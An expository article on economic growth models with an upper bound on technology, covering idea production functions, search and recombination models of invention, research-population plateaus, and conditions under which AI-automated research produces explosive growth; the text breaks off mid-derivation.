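# Economic growth models with an upper bound on attainable technology

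## How growth models represent technology, and what a ceiling on it means

An economic growth model is a small set of equations describing how an economy's output changes over time. Economists build such models to explain long rises in living standards, such as the increase in United States income per person from about $1,800 in 1850 to $33,000 at the start of this century (Charles Jones, *Growth and Ideas*, 2004). In most of these models, better technology is the long-run source of growth, and technology can improve for ever. A minority of models include a ceiling, a level of technology that no amount of research can pass. The ceiling makes little difference to an economy far below it, but it makes a large difference if progress speeds up, as in models where artificial intelligence (AI) takes over research and, unless something stops it, output reaches infinity on a particular date.

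### Output, inputs and ideas

The usual starting point is a production function, an equation that gives output from inputs:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, the value of the goods and services the economy produces in a year. K is capital, such as machines, buildings and computers. L is labour. The exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters relative to labour, and economists often put it near one third. A is the technology level, which determines how much output a given amount of labour and capital yields. If A doubles, the same people and machines produce twice as much.

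Economists can't measure A directly, so they infer its growth from the output growth that remains after they subtract the contributions of capital and labour. This remainder, called total factor productivity growth, reflects more than inventions. If a country removes barriers that kept able people out of jobs that suit them, measured A rises even if nobody has thought of anything new. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) lists this problem among the reasons why ideas are hard to measure.

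In the theory, though, A stands for ideas, such as designs, recipes, methods and software. Unlike objects, ideas can be used by everyone at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. Firms need a million computers to equip a million office workers, but a programmer has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it.

Because ideas are nonrival, production has increasing returns to scale. A chipmaker can double its output by building a second, identical factory, hiring as many workers again, and using the same chip design in both. Since this doubles output without any new ideas, doubling the stock of ideas too must more than double it. In the equation above, doubling K and L doubles Y, and doubling A as well quadruples it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head, so in these models a larger population, with more inventors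 in it, ends up richer per person.

### Where new ideas come from

A second equation, the idea production function, gives the growth of A from research. In Jones's 2021 version it is

Ȧ/A = R^λ · A^(−β)

Ȧ ("A-dot") is the yearly increase in A, so Ȧ/A is the growth rate of technology. R is research effort, in the simplest case the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. The effect is weaker when λ is smaller, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns to ideas, or how quickly each further percentage improvement gets harder to find as A rises.

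Jones, the economist Nicholas Bloom and two colleagues compared American productivity growth since the 1930s with research effort. Growth had held steady or declined while effort had multiplied, which fits a β of about 3 if λ is 1. With a β of 3, doubling A cuts the growth rate that the same research effort produces to one eighth. β is much lower for computer chips, about 0.2, but by the end of the period studied, chipmakers still needed 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s to keep transistor density growing at about 35 percent a year.

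A positive β does not by itself imply a ceiling. The equation has the solution

A = (A0^β + β·S)^(1/β)

where A0 is today's technology level and S is the sum of all effective research (R^λ, year by year) from now on. As long as a constant number of researchers stay at work, S keeps growing and so does A. Take A0 = 1, β = 3 and a growth rate that starts at 2 percent a year. A reaches 1.9 after a century, 3.9 after a millennium and 10 after some 16,650 years. Progress is dismal, but it passes every level in the end. For a real stop, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economics literature, β must itself rise without bound as A climbs.

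Technology can also level off because the number of researchers shrinks. If it shrinks by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to only a hundred years' worth at today's pace, and A in the same example stops at 1.9 with better ideas still undiscovered. Jones calls this outcome an "empty planet". More researchers would raise the level, so it is a plateau rather than a ceiling. If the number of researchers instead grows at a rate n, the standard result is that technology settles into steady growth of λn/β a year, which is zero when n is zero.

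AI raises the question of a ceiling because it could replace human researchers, the scarce input in this equation. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Further gains in software efficiency would then enlarge the research workforce, an effect that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "population growth for AI labor", and technology could approach a limit that seemed remote at the speed of human research.

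### Three shapes of growth

Exponential growth has a constant rate g:

Ȧ = g·A, with the solution A(t) = A0 · e^(gt)

If A grows 2 percent a year, it doubles about every 35 years and reaches 7.4 times its starting level after a century. American income per person has stayed close to a path of 2.0 percent annual growth since 1880, in the series that Jones (2026) plots in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

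Hyperbolic growth has a rate that rises with the level. Its simplest equation is

Ȧ = A^(1+φ), with the solution A(t) = (A0^(−φ) − φt)^(−1/φ)

where φ (phi) is positive. The growth rate is A^φ, so every gain in A makes the next gain come faster. The idea production function turns into this equation when research effort rises in proportion to A, as it might if better technology meant more artificial researchers: the growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and φ equals λ − β. If β exceeds λ, φ is negative and growth slows instead. With a positive φ, A passes every finite value before the date

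t* = 1/(φ · A0^φ)

The initial growth rate is A0^φ, so t* = 1/(φ × initial growth rate). With φ = 1 and initial growth of 2 percent a year, t* is 50 years away. A doubles in the first 25 years, again in the next 12.5, and again in the next 6.25.

Logistic growth starts out like exponential growth and then slows to nothing:

Ȧ = g·A·(1 − A/Ā), with the solution A(t) = Ā / (1 + (Ā/A0 − 1)·e^(−gt))

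Ā ("A-bar") is the technological ceiling. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. As A nears Ā, the bracket and the growth rate both shrink towards zero. The ratio Ā/A0 is the headroom, which measures how far A can rise from its starting level. With g at 2 percent and a headroom of 10, A reaches half the ceiling after about 110 years.

The table follows the three examples, each from a starting level of 1.

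| Year | Exponential (2% a year) | Hyperbolic (φ = 1, 2% at the start) | Logistic (g = 2%, ceiling at 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 7.4 | no value after year 50 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 54.6 | no value | 8.6 |

The exponential and logistic columns are hard to tell apart in the early rows, even more so with a higher ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 instead of 10, the logistic path reaches 6.9 after a century, compared with 7.4 for the exponential, so an economy can move toward a ceiling for a hundred years with almost no sign of it.

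A model can also let technology grow without slowing until it reaches the ceiling, then stop. On the hyperbolic path, A reaches a ceiling of 10 in year 45 and a ceiling of 1,000 about eighteen days before year 50. When growth is hyperbolic, the height of the ceiling therefore greatly affects the final level of technology but has very little effect on when technology reaches it.

### Two kinds of explosion

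Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion, or "singularity", that writers on AI often fail to separate. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as on the hyperbolic path. They interpret the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the singularity around 2045, as expecting Type I, and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge as expecting Type II.

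Type I growth can come from an economy in which machines do all the work and technology improves at a steady rate. Output grows partly because machines get better and partly because the economy reinvests output in more of them, and reinvestment contributes more to growth as A rises. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a purely mathematical case, Ȧ = A·log(A), where log is the natural logarithm. The solution is a double exponential. From a starting level of 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every date. Rising growth rates therefore don't prove that a singularity will follow.

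Type II results still appear in current work. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates an economy that automates both production and research. If the whole economy behaves as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060; if AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Proponents mean that a hyperbola could fit the path well over a long stretch, perhaps many orders of magnitude, before something else takes over. A technological ceiling is one possible reason the hyperbola would stop fitting.

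### Three meanings of a limit

People who argue about limits to growth often run together three claims that do not imply one another.

A ceiling on technology can mean that there is a limit to how good ideas can be, so that A itself is bounded. A finite number of possible ideas would guarantee this, but it could also hold with infinitely many, if ever better ideas only approached a limit. Jones in 2004 described ideas as instructions for arranging atoms. Even twenty objects have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orderings, and someone who had tried one every second since the universe began would have got through less than a fifth of them. Jones thought that such calculations disposed of the worry about running out of ideas. He also recorded the economist George Akerlof's reply to one of them: "Yes, but how many of them are like chicken ice cream?" The reply is a strong one, because most of the possible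 arrangements could be worthless, and the calculations don't show how good the best idea is. Models with a finite stock of ideas allow for the possibility that useful ideas are limited.

A different claim is that efficiency, the output per unit of some resource, has a limit. Carnot's theorem in thermodynamics, for example, caps the share of heat that an engine can turn into work, however well the engine is designed. Aghion and colleagues allow for such limits by setting a maximum on productivity at physical tasks that holds even for a superintelligent researcher. This maximum applies to one process and is measured in physical units. It limits A for the whole economy only if people cannot do without the process and cannot shift towards goods they value more per unit of energy or material.

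The remaining claim, about total output, rests on a fixed factor, which is an input such as land, energy or matter that nobody can accumulate without limit. Its effect on growth depends on how well other inputs can replace it. Trammell and Korinek show that growth stalls if output cannot be produced without the factor and nothing makes the factor more productive. If machines do all the work and can partly replace the factor, and the factor earns 5 percent of income, then each 1 percent of technological progress brings 20 percent growth in output once capital has caught up. They doubt that a hard constraint will limit growth soon, because natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani attribute much of the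 long dispute over this point, often between natural scientists and economists, to the lack of a common framework, with one side starting from finite resources and the other from productivity and substitution.

A ceiling on technology thus does not necessarily limit output. With A stuck at Ā, an economy whose machines can build more machines may keep growing through reinvestment alone, which economists call AK growth. Output can also stall while A rises forever, if the improvements don't reduce the amount of an essential, fixed-supply input needed per unit of output.

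### What evidence could settle

Mathematical models can show what would follow if technology had a ceiling or had none, but not whether the real economy has one. Models of AI research feedback focus on one loop, and researchers can try to measure its strength. But Ord proves that a singularity depends on returns at every level of technology, A, up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm a singularity nor rule it out without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

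Long historical series could show whether growth has bent like a logistic curve, provided that the bend has begun. Economic statistics, such as capital's share of income, could show growth starting to accelerate. The absence of such signs would be weaker evidence, because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, an explosion that starts inside research would give little warning in the usual indicators. Physics can bound the efficiency of particular processes and so suggest how much they can still improve. These bounds don't show when the limits would be reached, and turning a bound on engines or computers into a bound on A takes further assumptions about what people will want to buy.

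## Models in which ideas run out

The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" covers two situations that can look alike for centuries. One is diminishing returns, where each improvement takes more research than the last but enough research can still reach any level of technology. The other is depletion, where the number of possible improvements is finite, so technology reaches a ceiling once researchers have found them all.

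### Diminishing returns and depletion

The power-law idea production function describes diminishing returns: A rises for as long as cumulative research, S, keeps rising. The simplest equation for depletion, with a constant number of researchers, is

Ȧ = c·(Ā − A), with the solution A(t) = Ā − (Ā − A0)·e^(−ct)

The bracket is the part of the stock that nobody has found yet, and c is the fraction of it that researchers find each year, so the yearly gain shrinks as less remains to be found. Because existing ideas don't help researchers find new ones, growth slows from the beginning, whereas a logistic path starts out exponential.

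Suppose two economies start at a technology level of 1, grow 2 percent in the first year and keep the same number of researchers forever. One has diminishing returns with β = 3. The other has a finite stock of ideas and a technology ceiling of 4, which makes c about 0.0067.

| Year | Diminishing returns: level | Growth per year | Depletion: level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 2.0% |
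| 50 | 1.6 | 0.50% | 1.9 | 0.77% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.29% | 2.5 | 0.42% |
| 200 | 2.4 | 0.15% | 3.2 | 0.16% |
| 500 | 3.1 | 0.06% | 3.9 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.03% | 4.0 | under 0.001% |
| 2,000 | 4.9 | 0.02% | 4.0 | almost nothing |

The economy with the ceiling is ahead for more than a thousand years, and it also grows faster for the first two centuries. Someone comparing the two in year 100 would probably guess wrong about which one was running out of ideas, so slowing growth does not show that an economy has a ceiling.

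Estimates of β don't settle the matter either. In the depletion economy, β measured at technology level A would be Ā/(Ā − A). That is 1.3 at the start, 2 when A reaches 2, and 10 when A reaches 3.6, so it rises without bound, as Trammell and Korinek say it must for progress to stop. The American estimate of about 3 fits a power law that holds forever, but it also fits an economy whose technology has reached two thirds of its ceiling. Because the estimate is a single average over several decades, it doesn't show whether β has been rising. Jones reports estimates for particular fields that range from 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. A crop could have a high β because it is close to its biological maximum or merely because it gets steadily harder to improve.

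The two economies diverge when research becomes abundant. A million years' worth of research at the starting pace would take the economy with diminishing returns to a level of 39 and leave the other at 4. This difference matters only if anyone or anything could supply that much research.

### Research as search

Neither equation explains why ideas get harder to find. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, the economist Samuel Kortum (1997) offered an explanation by treating research as a search through techniques of varying quality. He wanted to account for the fact that research employment in the United States had grown sixfold over four decades, while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant.

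Kortum had already used the mechanism three years earlier. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) assumes that each researcher has ideas at random moments. An idea is a way of making some product, and its quality is a random draw from a probability distribution that never changes. If the idea beats every earlier technique for that product, the researcher patents it and producers switch to it; otherwise it is useless. As the best technique improves, fewer new ideas beat it, so researchers need more ideas for each patent.

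After D independent draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/D. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives the example of daily temperatures. If there is no trend and a thousand days are on record, the chance that today is the hottest so far is about one in a thousand. Each doubling of the total number of draws therefore brings about 0.7 new records on average, whatever distribution the draws come from. For a steady flow of patents, draws must come ever faster, which is how Kortum's model reconciles a growing number of researchers with a flat patent count.

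How much better each record is depends on the distribution's upper tail, the part that contains the best techniques. After D draws, the best one typically lies near the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/D. The table applies this rule to four distributions:

- A Pareto distribution has a fat tail. Here the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−3).
- An exponential distribution has a thin tail, with a chance of e^(−x).
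- A Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans, has a thinner tail still. It has no maximum, but the chance of a very high draw collapses.
- A uniform distribution has a bounded range. Every value between 0 and 4 is equally likely, and nothing lies above 4.

| Number of draws | Pareto | Exponential | Gompertz | Uniform, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 3.996 |
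| 1 million | 100 | 13.8 | 2.7 | 3.999996 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 20.7 | 3.1 | just under 4 |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 27.6 | 3.4 | just under 4 |

With the Pareto tail, the best technique improves by a fixed percentage whenever the number of draws, D, grows by a fixed percentage. Here the best draw rises as D^(1/3), so draws that accumulate at 6 percent a year give productivity growth of 2 percent. Once S is large, the power law with β = 3 behaves the same way, with A rising as S^(1/3), so β measures how thin the tail is.

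With the exponential tail, each thousandfold increase in draws adds the same 6.9 to productivity. If draws accumulate at a constant percentage rate, productivity rises along a straight line, so its growth rate falls towards zero but never reaches it. In the uniform case, a draw helps only if it lands in the gap between the current best and the ceiling, and such a draw closes half of the gap on average. Expected progress per draw therefore falls in proportion to the square of the gap. The Gompertz distribution has no ceiling, yet its column stays below the bounded one throughout, and it would take around 10^23 draws to pass 4.

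Kortum inferred the distribution from the facts. If patents arrive at a constant rate and productivity grows at a constant rate, the average patent must be a constant percentage improvement, and he proved that within the model only a Pareto distribution has this property. A Pareto distribution has no maximum, but his argument does not rule out a ceiling, because it covers only the qualities that researchers have already sampled. Suppose that the Pareto distribution in the table ends at 100. The cut-off lowers the best draw by 0.03 percent when it would otherwise have been 10, and by only 4 percent when it would have been 50.

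The model also needs the number of researchers to keep growing. *Innovation as a search process*, a lecture note on Kortum's work, shows that growth otherwise falls to zero, because the same researchers go on searching "the same old distribution" while the standard they have to beat keeps rising. The note therefore lets the worst possible discovery improve in proportion to the current best, which keeps growth constant even with a constant number of researchers. The justification is that researchers learn, and direct their search towards techniques more advanced than any they would have thought of before. That is plausible up to a point, but the assumption gives researchers a proportionally better distribution after every success, so ideas can never run out.

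### Recipes and thin tails

Kortum's result depends on techniques following a Pareto distribution, and there is no obvious reason why they should. Jones produced growth without that assumption by returning to an older idea, that new ideas are mostly combinations of existing ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press.

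In Jones's model, an idea is a recipe that either includes or omits each available ingredient. Research adds ingredients, and each new one doubles the number of possible recipes. Ten ingredients make 2^10, or 1,024, recipes, 20 make about a million, and 40 make about a trillion. Each recipe has a productivity drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses the most productive recipe that researchers have evaluated.

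With an exponential tail, the best draw grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. N ingredients give 2^N draws, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients: about 6.9 with 10, 13.9 with 20 and 27.7 with 40. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, the number of ingredients and productivity eventually do too. The tail is exponentially thinner than Kortum's, but productivity keeps growing because the number of draws rises exponentially faster.

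Jones found that the normal distribution gives the same result, with productivity growing half as fast as the number of ingredients. With a lognormal distribution, which has a somewhat fatter tail, the growth rate rises over time. With a Gompertz distribution, productivity grows only linearly, even though the number of recipes grows so quickly.

All of these distributions are unbounded, as Jones's general condition for steady growth requires. If productivity instead came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 4, forty ingredients would bring the economy to within a few trillionths of the ceiling, and the next forty would add practically nothing. Combination on that scale makes the economy reach the ceiling sooner but doesn't remove it. As Akerlof's quip about chicken ice cream implies, the number of possible ideas matters much less than the value of the best one.

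Patent data provide some evidence on the shape of the tail. Kortum emphasised that US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019, however, the patent office granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them to domestic inventors, which makes the series look more like exponential growth. In Kortum's model, a rise of that size should have multiplied economic growth by eight. Changes in patent law may account for part of the rise. But Jones also used a series of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers had identified by comparing the text of each patent with earlier and later ones. That series grew more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it hardly changed between 1950 and 1980.

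If patents mark new records, and the number of patents rises every year without faster growth, then each record is a smaller step. That points to a thin tail rather than a fat one, which supports Jones over Kortum. It is much weaker evidence about a ceiling, because an exponential distribution cut off at some very high value would produce the same records until the best recipe came close to the cutoff.

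One weakness of the model is that researchers could hardly test a trillion recipes. Jones answers that people reject the bad ones at a glance, as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves, and that the number of recipes worth serious attention grows only as fast as the number of researchers. Another weakness is that the model treats each recipe's productivity as independent of all the others, even those that differ by a single ingredient. Jones expects the result to hold if the correlation between recipes falls off quickly, but leaves the question open.

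A third problem is that the incentive to invent can weaken. With an exponential tail, the gap between the best recipe and the runner-up stays the same size as both improve, so it shrinks as a percentage. If a firm can charge only for its lead over the next-best rival, the reward for inventing shrinks and growth fades, even though many better recipes remain undiscovered. Jones takes this as a reason to look for a better theory of profit margins, since the same economy would grow steadily if it allocated its researchers optimally.

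### Technologies that mature

In the search models, all possible techniques belong to one distribution. In another group of models, each technology has its own limit, and the question is where the next technology comes from.

Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, begins by criticizing models in which workers get better at a job for as long as they do it. If practice alone could raise productivity without limit, technology should have improved fairly steadily throughout history, because people have always made things, but it stagnated for very long periods. For millennia, Europeans harnessed horses by the throat, which partly choked them, until the Avars brought a better harness in the sixth century. China made extraordinary progress until the mid-thirteenth century and then almost none until the nineteenth.

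Young saw that diminishing returns would not explain the Chinese case. In the usual model, each extra unit of experience adds less than the one before, but a growing population still keeps productivity rising, just as a growing number of researchers sustains growth in Jones's work. China's population grew enormously in those six centuries while its technology stagnated, which fits a bound better. Chinese producers later advanced by adopting European techniques, so the bound was on what they could learn by practicing their existing methods, and better technology was possible all along.

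The model orders all past and future goods by sophistication, s. N is the most sophisticated good invented so far, and T is the most sophisticated good that workers have fully learned to make. Goods up to T are mature, which means that making one takes a·e^(−s) hours of labour, where a is a constant, and further practice will not reduce that. Goods between T and N are still immature and take a·e^(s−2T) hours. A good one unit beyond T takes about 2.7 times as much labour as the good at T, but once workers have mastered it, it takes only about 1/2.7 as much as that good.

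New goods are thus worse than old ones at first, which matches the history Young cites. Even with James Watt's separate condenser of 1765, the steam engine was useful mainly for pumping water out of mines, and in 1869 water still provided 48 percent of the primary power in American manufacturing.

Learning raises T, the index of the most advanced mature good, only while people work on immature goods, and T can't pass N, the index of the newest good invented. Learning therefore stops unless invention keeps raising N. But if N gets too far ahead of T, the newest goods cost too much to make and invention becomes unprofitable. If markets are small or invention is costly, nobody invents and growth ends. If markets are very large or invention is cheap, the pace of learning limits invention, and a research subsidy has no effect on long-run growth. In between, both invention and learning affect long-run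 growth.

So the economy can stagnate while better goods remain further along the line. Young assumes that the line has no end. If it did end, the economy would reach a ceiling when the last good matured.

In Ola Olsson's *Knowledge as a Set in Idea Space* (2000), ideas run out because of the way people make new ones. The model represents ideas as points in a space of many dimensions. Ordinary research, which Olsson calls normal science, blends existing ideas, and each blend lies on the straight line between the ideas that went into it. If three ideas form the corners of a triangle, blending fills in the edges and then the interior, but never produces an idea outside the triangle. Once the set of known ideas is convex, meaning that it already contains every blend of its members, researchers have no new blends left to make, even though the triangle contains infinitely many points.

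New opportunities then have to come from a paradigm shift, a leap to a point outside the set. According to *Knowledge as a Set in Idea Space*, only such a shift can overcome diminishing returns to research. Olsson and Frey (2002), in *Entrepreneurship as Recombinant Growth*, reach the same conclusion for entrepreneurs who combine ideas, and add that combining ideas costs more as the technological distance between them grows.

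Jones and Olsson both start from combination but reach opposite results, mainly because they differ on what a combination can be worth. In Jones's model, a recipe's productivity doesn't depend on the quality of its ingredients, so two mediocre ideas can make a superb one. In Olsson's, a blend always lies between its parts. The printing press seems closer to Jones's case, since it did something that neither a wine press nor a pot of ink could do, while a slightly better alloy seems closer to Olsson's. Jones cites research finding that more than three quarters of recent American patents rest on a new combination of existing technologies, compared with half in the nineteenth century, but this count doesn't measure how good the combinations are.

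In later work, Olsson explains the leaps in economic terms. *Technological Opportunity and Growth* (2005) treats opportunity as a resource that people use up in the short run and renew in the long run. *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?* argues that radical innovation is profitable only when small improvements have nearly exhausted existing opportunities and pushed profits and income growth towards zero. On this account, growth is slowest just before a new wave begins, so an economist observing the slowdown might well conclude that technology had reached its ceiling.

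In slides for a 2023 workshop, Jones drew research productivity as a curve that runs from the past to today and then splits into branches. On one branch, returns to research increase. On a second, productivity moves in waves, each set off by a general-purpose technology (one used across the whole economy, such as electricity). A third bends down and is labeled "Run out of ideas".

### The fishermen and the pond

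Aghion and colleagues describe two reasons why research might get harder, and think AI may overcome only one of them. The first is the burden of knowledge. To reach the frontier, a researcher has to learn what earlier generations found out, and there is more of it every year. This is a limit of human minds, so an AI that could take in far more of what people know might escape it. The second is fishing out, the process in Kortum's model, in which researchers find the easy ideas first. They think this would hold back an AI too, because AI would not change which ideas there are to find.

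The point is a good one, but its strength depends on how the quality of techniques is distributed. Suppose that AI raised the total number of draws from a thousand to a billion. The best technique would become a hundred times better in the Pareto column of the table, three times better in the exponential column, and 0.1 percent better in the uniform column. Fishing out alone does not rule out enormous gains from AI, but it does if the good techniques still to be found are few and not much better than those already found.

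The burden of knowledge also affects how to interpret the estimates of β. If human limits cause part of the measured difficulty, β overstates how hard the same ideas would be for a machine to find, and returns to AI research would diminish more slowly than the human record suggests. Data on productivity and research effort alone are not enough to determine how much of the estimate of 3 comes from human limits and how much from the difficulty of the ideas themselves.

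Aghion and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI might make it easier to open up new lines of products. This could more than offset the falling returns within existing lines, so that ideas became easier to find overall. In Olsson's terms, AI would then be producing paradigm shifts as well as filling in triangles. The search models can't be used to work out how many new lines there are to find, because each model takes its distribution as given.

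### A plateau without a ceiling

Technology can also level off when the supply of good ideas is unlimited, as it does in Jones's "empty planet". If the number of researchers falls at a constant rate η (eta), the power law gives the level at which technology stops:

A* = A0 · (1 + β·g/(λη))^(1/β)

Here g is the initial growth rate of technology. With β = 3, g = 2 percent, λ = 1 and researchers declining by 1 percent a year, the bracket is 1 + 0.06/0.01 = 7, and its cube root is 1.9, as in the earlier example. Technology gets most of the way to this limit fairly soon, reaching 1.5 after fifty years, 1.7 after a century and 1.8 after two centuries, when only 14 percent of the researchers are left.

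A faster decline in population lowers the plateau, to 1.6 if the number of researchers falls by 2 percent a year. The plateau is higher if ideas get harder to find more slowly. With the β of 0.2 estimated for computer chips, A levels off at 5.4. If ideas did not get harder to find at all (β = 0), the formula would become A0·e^(g/(λη)), and A would still level off, at 7.4.

The premise is plausible. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. Jones gives fertility rates for 2015 to 2020 of 1.3 in Italy and Spain, 1.4 in Japan, 1.7 in China and in the rich countries as a group, and 1.8 in the United States. The world rate was still 2.5. Even if the population shrinks, the number of researchers need not fall for a long time, since only one or two people in a thousand do research. Jones thinks the number could grow threefold or even sevenfold as China, India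 and other countries develop and as more women become inventors.

An increase in the number of researchers can raise a plateau but not a ceiling. For example, if the number of researchers jumped sevenfold today and then declined by 1 percent a year, technology would stop at 3.5 instead of 1.9.

Technology can also stop well short of its ceiling. Take the finite stock from the start of this comparison, with Ā = 4, and let the number of researchers decline by 1 percent a year. Technology stops at 2.5, because researchers run out before ideas do. With seven times as many researchers, it would stop just below 4. With seventy times as many, which would probably require machines that do research, it would stop at 4, whereas under diminishing returns it would reach 7.5.

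## When AI automates research and there is a best possible technology

Human research depends on the number of people, which grows slowly and may shrink. Machines that do research can escape this limit because an economy can use its output to build more of them. Better technology raises output, the extra output can be used to build more machines, and the machines find better technology. This loop can drive growth to infinity in finite time if technology has no upper bound. If there is a best possible technology, technology cannot improve past it, but output may keep growing.

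### How automation offsets diminishing returns

Jones treats research as a set of tasks, some of which machines can do. If α is the share of research tasks that machines do, the idea production function becomes

Ȧ/A = A^(−β) · K^α · R^(1−α)

where R now counts only the human researchers. (In the first production function α was the exponent on capital in making goods. That exponent is a from here on.) Suppose that people still make all the goods, so that Y = A·L, and that the population L grows at a rate n. In the long run capital grows in step with output, so K is proportional to A·L. If a fixed share of people do research, R is proportional to L. Substituting both gives

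Ȧ/A = κ · L · A^(−(β−α))

where κ is a constant. Growth can be steady only if A^(β−α) rises exactly as fast as L, which means that (β − α)·g = n, or

g = n/(β − α)

Automation therefore offsets part of the diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find at the rate β, but each improvement also leads to more research machines, so the net rate is β − α. The table shows steady growth in technology when the population grows 1 percent a year.

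| Share of research tasks that machines do | β = 3 | β = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 0.37% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 0.42% | 15% |
| 90% | 0.48% | explosion |
| 100% | 0.50% | explosion |

In the right-hand column, growth explodes when machines do more than two thirds of the research, because α then exceeds β. The growth rate rises with A, and the path is a hyperbola with φ = α − β. If α and β are equal, growth speeds up with the population but stays finite at every date. If β is two thirds, machines do all the research, the population is constant and growth starts at 2 percent, the singularity is about 150 years away, or somewhat further if capital lags behind output as growth accelerates.

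Growth does not explode in the left-hand column, because a share cannot exceed 1 and the American estimate of β is about 3. Full automation of research raises long-run growth only from n/3 to n/2. Trammell and Korinek get the same figures, and they cite another estimate that allows for the decline in researchers' average talent as the profession has expanded. AI would avoid this decline, since an economy could run many copies of its best researcher. On that estimate, full automation would raise growth from 0.6n to 1.5n, still without an explosion. Either way, they expect a temporary burst of growth while capital pours into research, since spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of American output today and could rise a long way.

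Jones questions the whole mechanism. Laboratories, computers, lasers and the internet have been automating research for a century, yet American growth has not increased. This suggests that the simple version leaves something out, but it doesn't refute the mechanism, since growth might have fallen without this automation.

### Machines that make goods, ideas or both

In the formula above, people do the factory work. Aghion and colleagues analyze cases where machines replace people in factories, in research, or in part of each.

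In their Example 1, machines do every task in making goods, while technology improves at a steady rate g for reasons outside the model. Output is then Y = A·K, and A has a simple meaning: it is the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at s·A − δ, and output at

g + s·A − δ

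If s = 20 percent, δ = 5 percent, g = 2 percent and A = 0.4, so that a machine takes two and a half years to produce its own replacement, output grows 5 percent a year at first. After 35 years, A has doubled and output grows 13 percent a year. The growth rate reaches 29 percent after 69 years and 61 percent after 104. This is a Type I explosion, and it does not require AI to do research.

Example 2 reverses the arrangement. People make the goods, and machines do all the research:

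Ȧ = K · A^φ, with φ positive

φ corresponds to 1 − β, so this is the case of full automation with β below 1. The proof that it leads to a singularity is short. Suppose that A and K grew at the same rate. The ratio of A to K would then be constant, and since that ratio governs how fast capital grows, capital would grow steadily. But the growth rate of A equals (K/A)·A^φ, which would be accelerating, so the two rates cannot be equal. A must eventually grow faster than K. Now multiply the two growth rates together. With the constants set to 1 and no depreciation, K and A cancel and leave A^φ. Since A has the larger of the two rates, its square exceeds A^φ, so

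Ȧ/A > A^(φ/2)

If a quantity's growth rate rises at least as fast as a positive power of its level, the quantity reaches infinity in finite time, as a simple hyperbola does.

Example 3 is the most interesting, because people keep some of the work in both places. Machines do a share a of the tasks in making goods and a share α of the tasks in research. In the notation used here, a singularity follows if

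(1/(1−a)) · (α/β) > 1

The left-hand side measures how strongly the loop feeds itself. If technology improves by 1 percent, capital eventually rises by 1/(1−a) percent, because part of the extra output is invested. If capital rises by 1 percent, technology eventually improves by α/β percent. With a at one third, α at 1 and β at 3, the product of these two effects is 1.5 × 1/3, or 0.5. A 1 percent improvement in technology then leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. If the product is above 1, each round is bigger than the last. With β at 3 and fully automated research, that happens once machines do more than two thirds of the work of making goods.

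The condition is correct, but the published proof of this result contained a mistake because its final inequality did not follow. Trammell pointed this out to Jones and supplied a correct proof. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, circulated a shorter one, which OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced in December 2025 when Jones asked it for a derivation. This proof replaces K and A with powers of themselves, chosen so that the diminishing returns within each equation disappear and only the feedback between the equations remains.

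When machines do everything, β no longer decides whether there is a singularity. Trammell and Korinek state that growth is then hyperbolic for any β, and the reason takes only a few lines. Let technology follow Ȧ/A = c·K·A^(−β), where c is a constant, and let capital follow K̇ = s·A·K, ignoring depreciation. Dividing the change in K by the change in A^β gives s·A/(β·c), which integrates to a K that is eventually proportional to A^(β+1). Putting this back into the first equation gives

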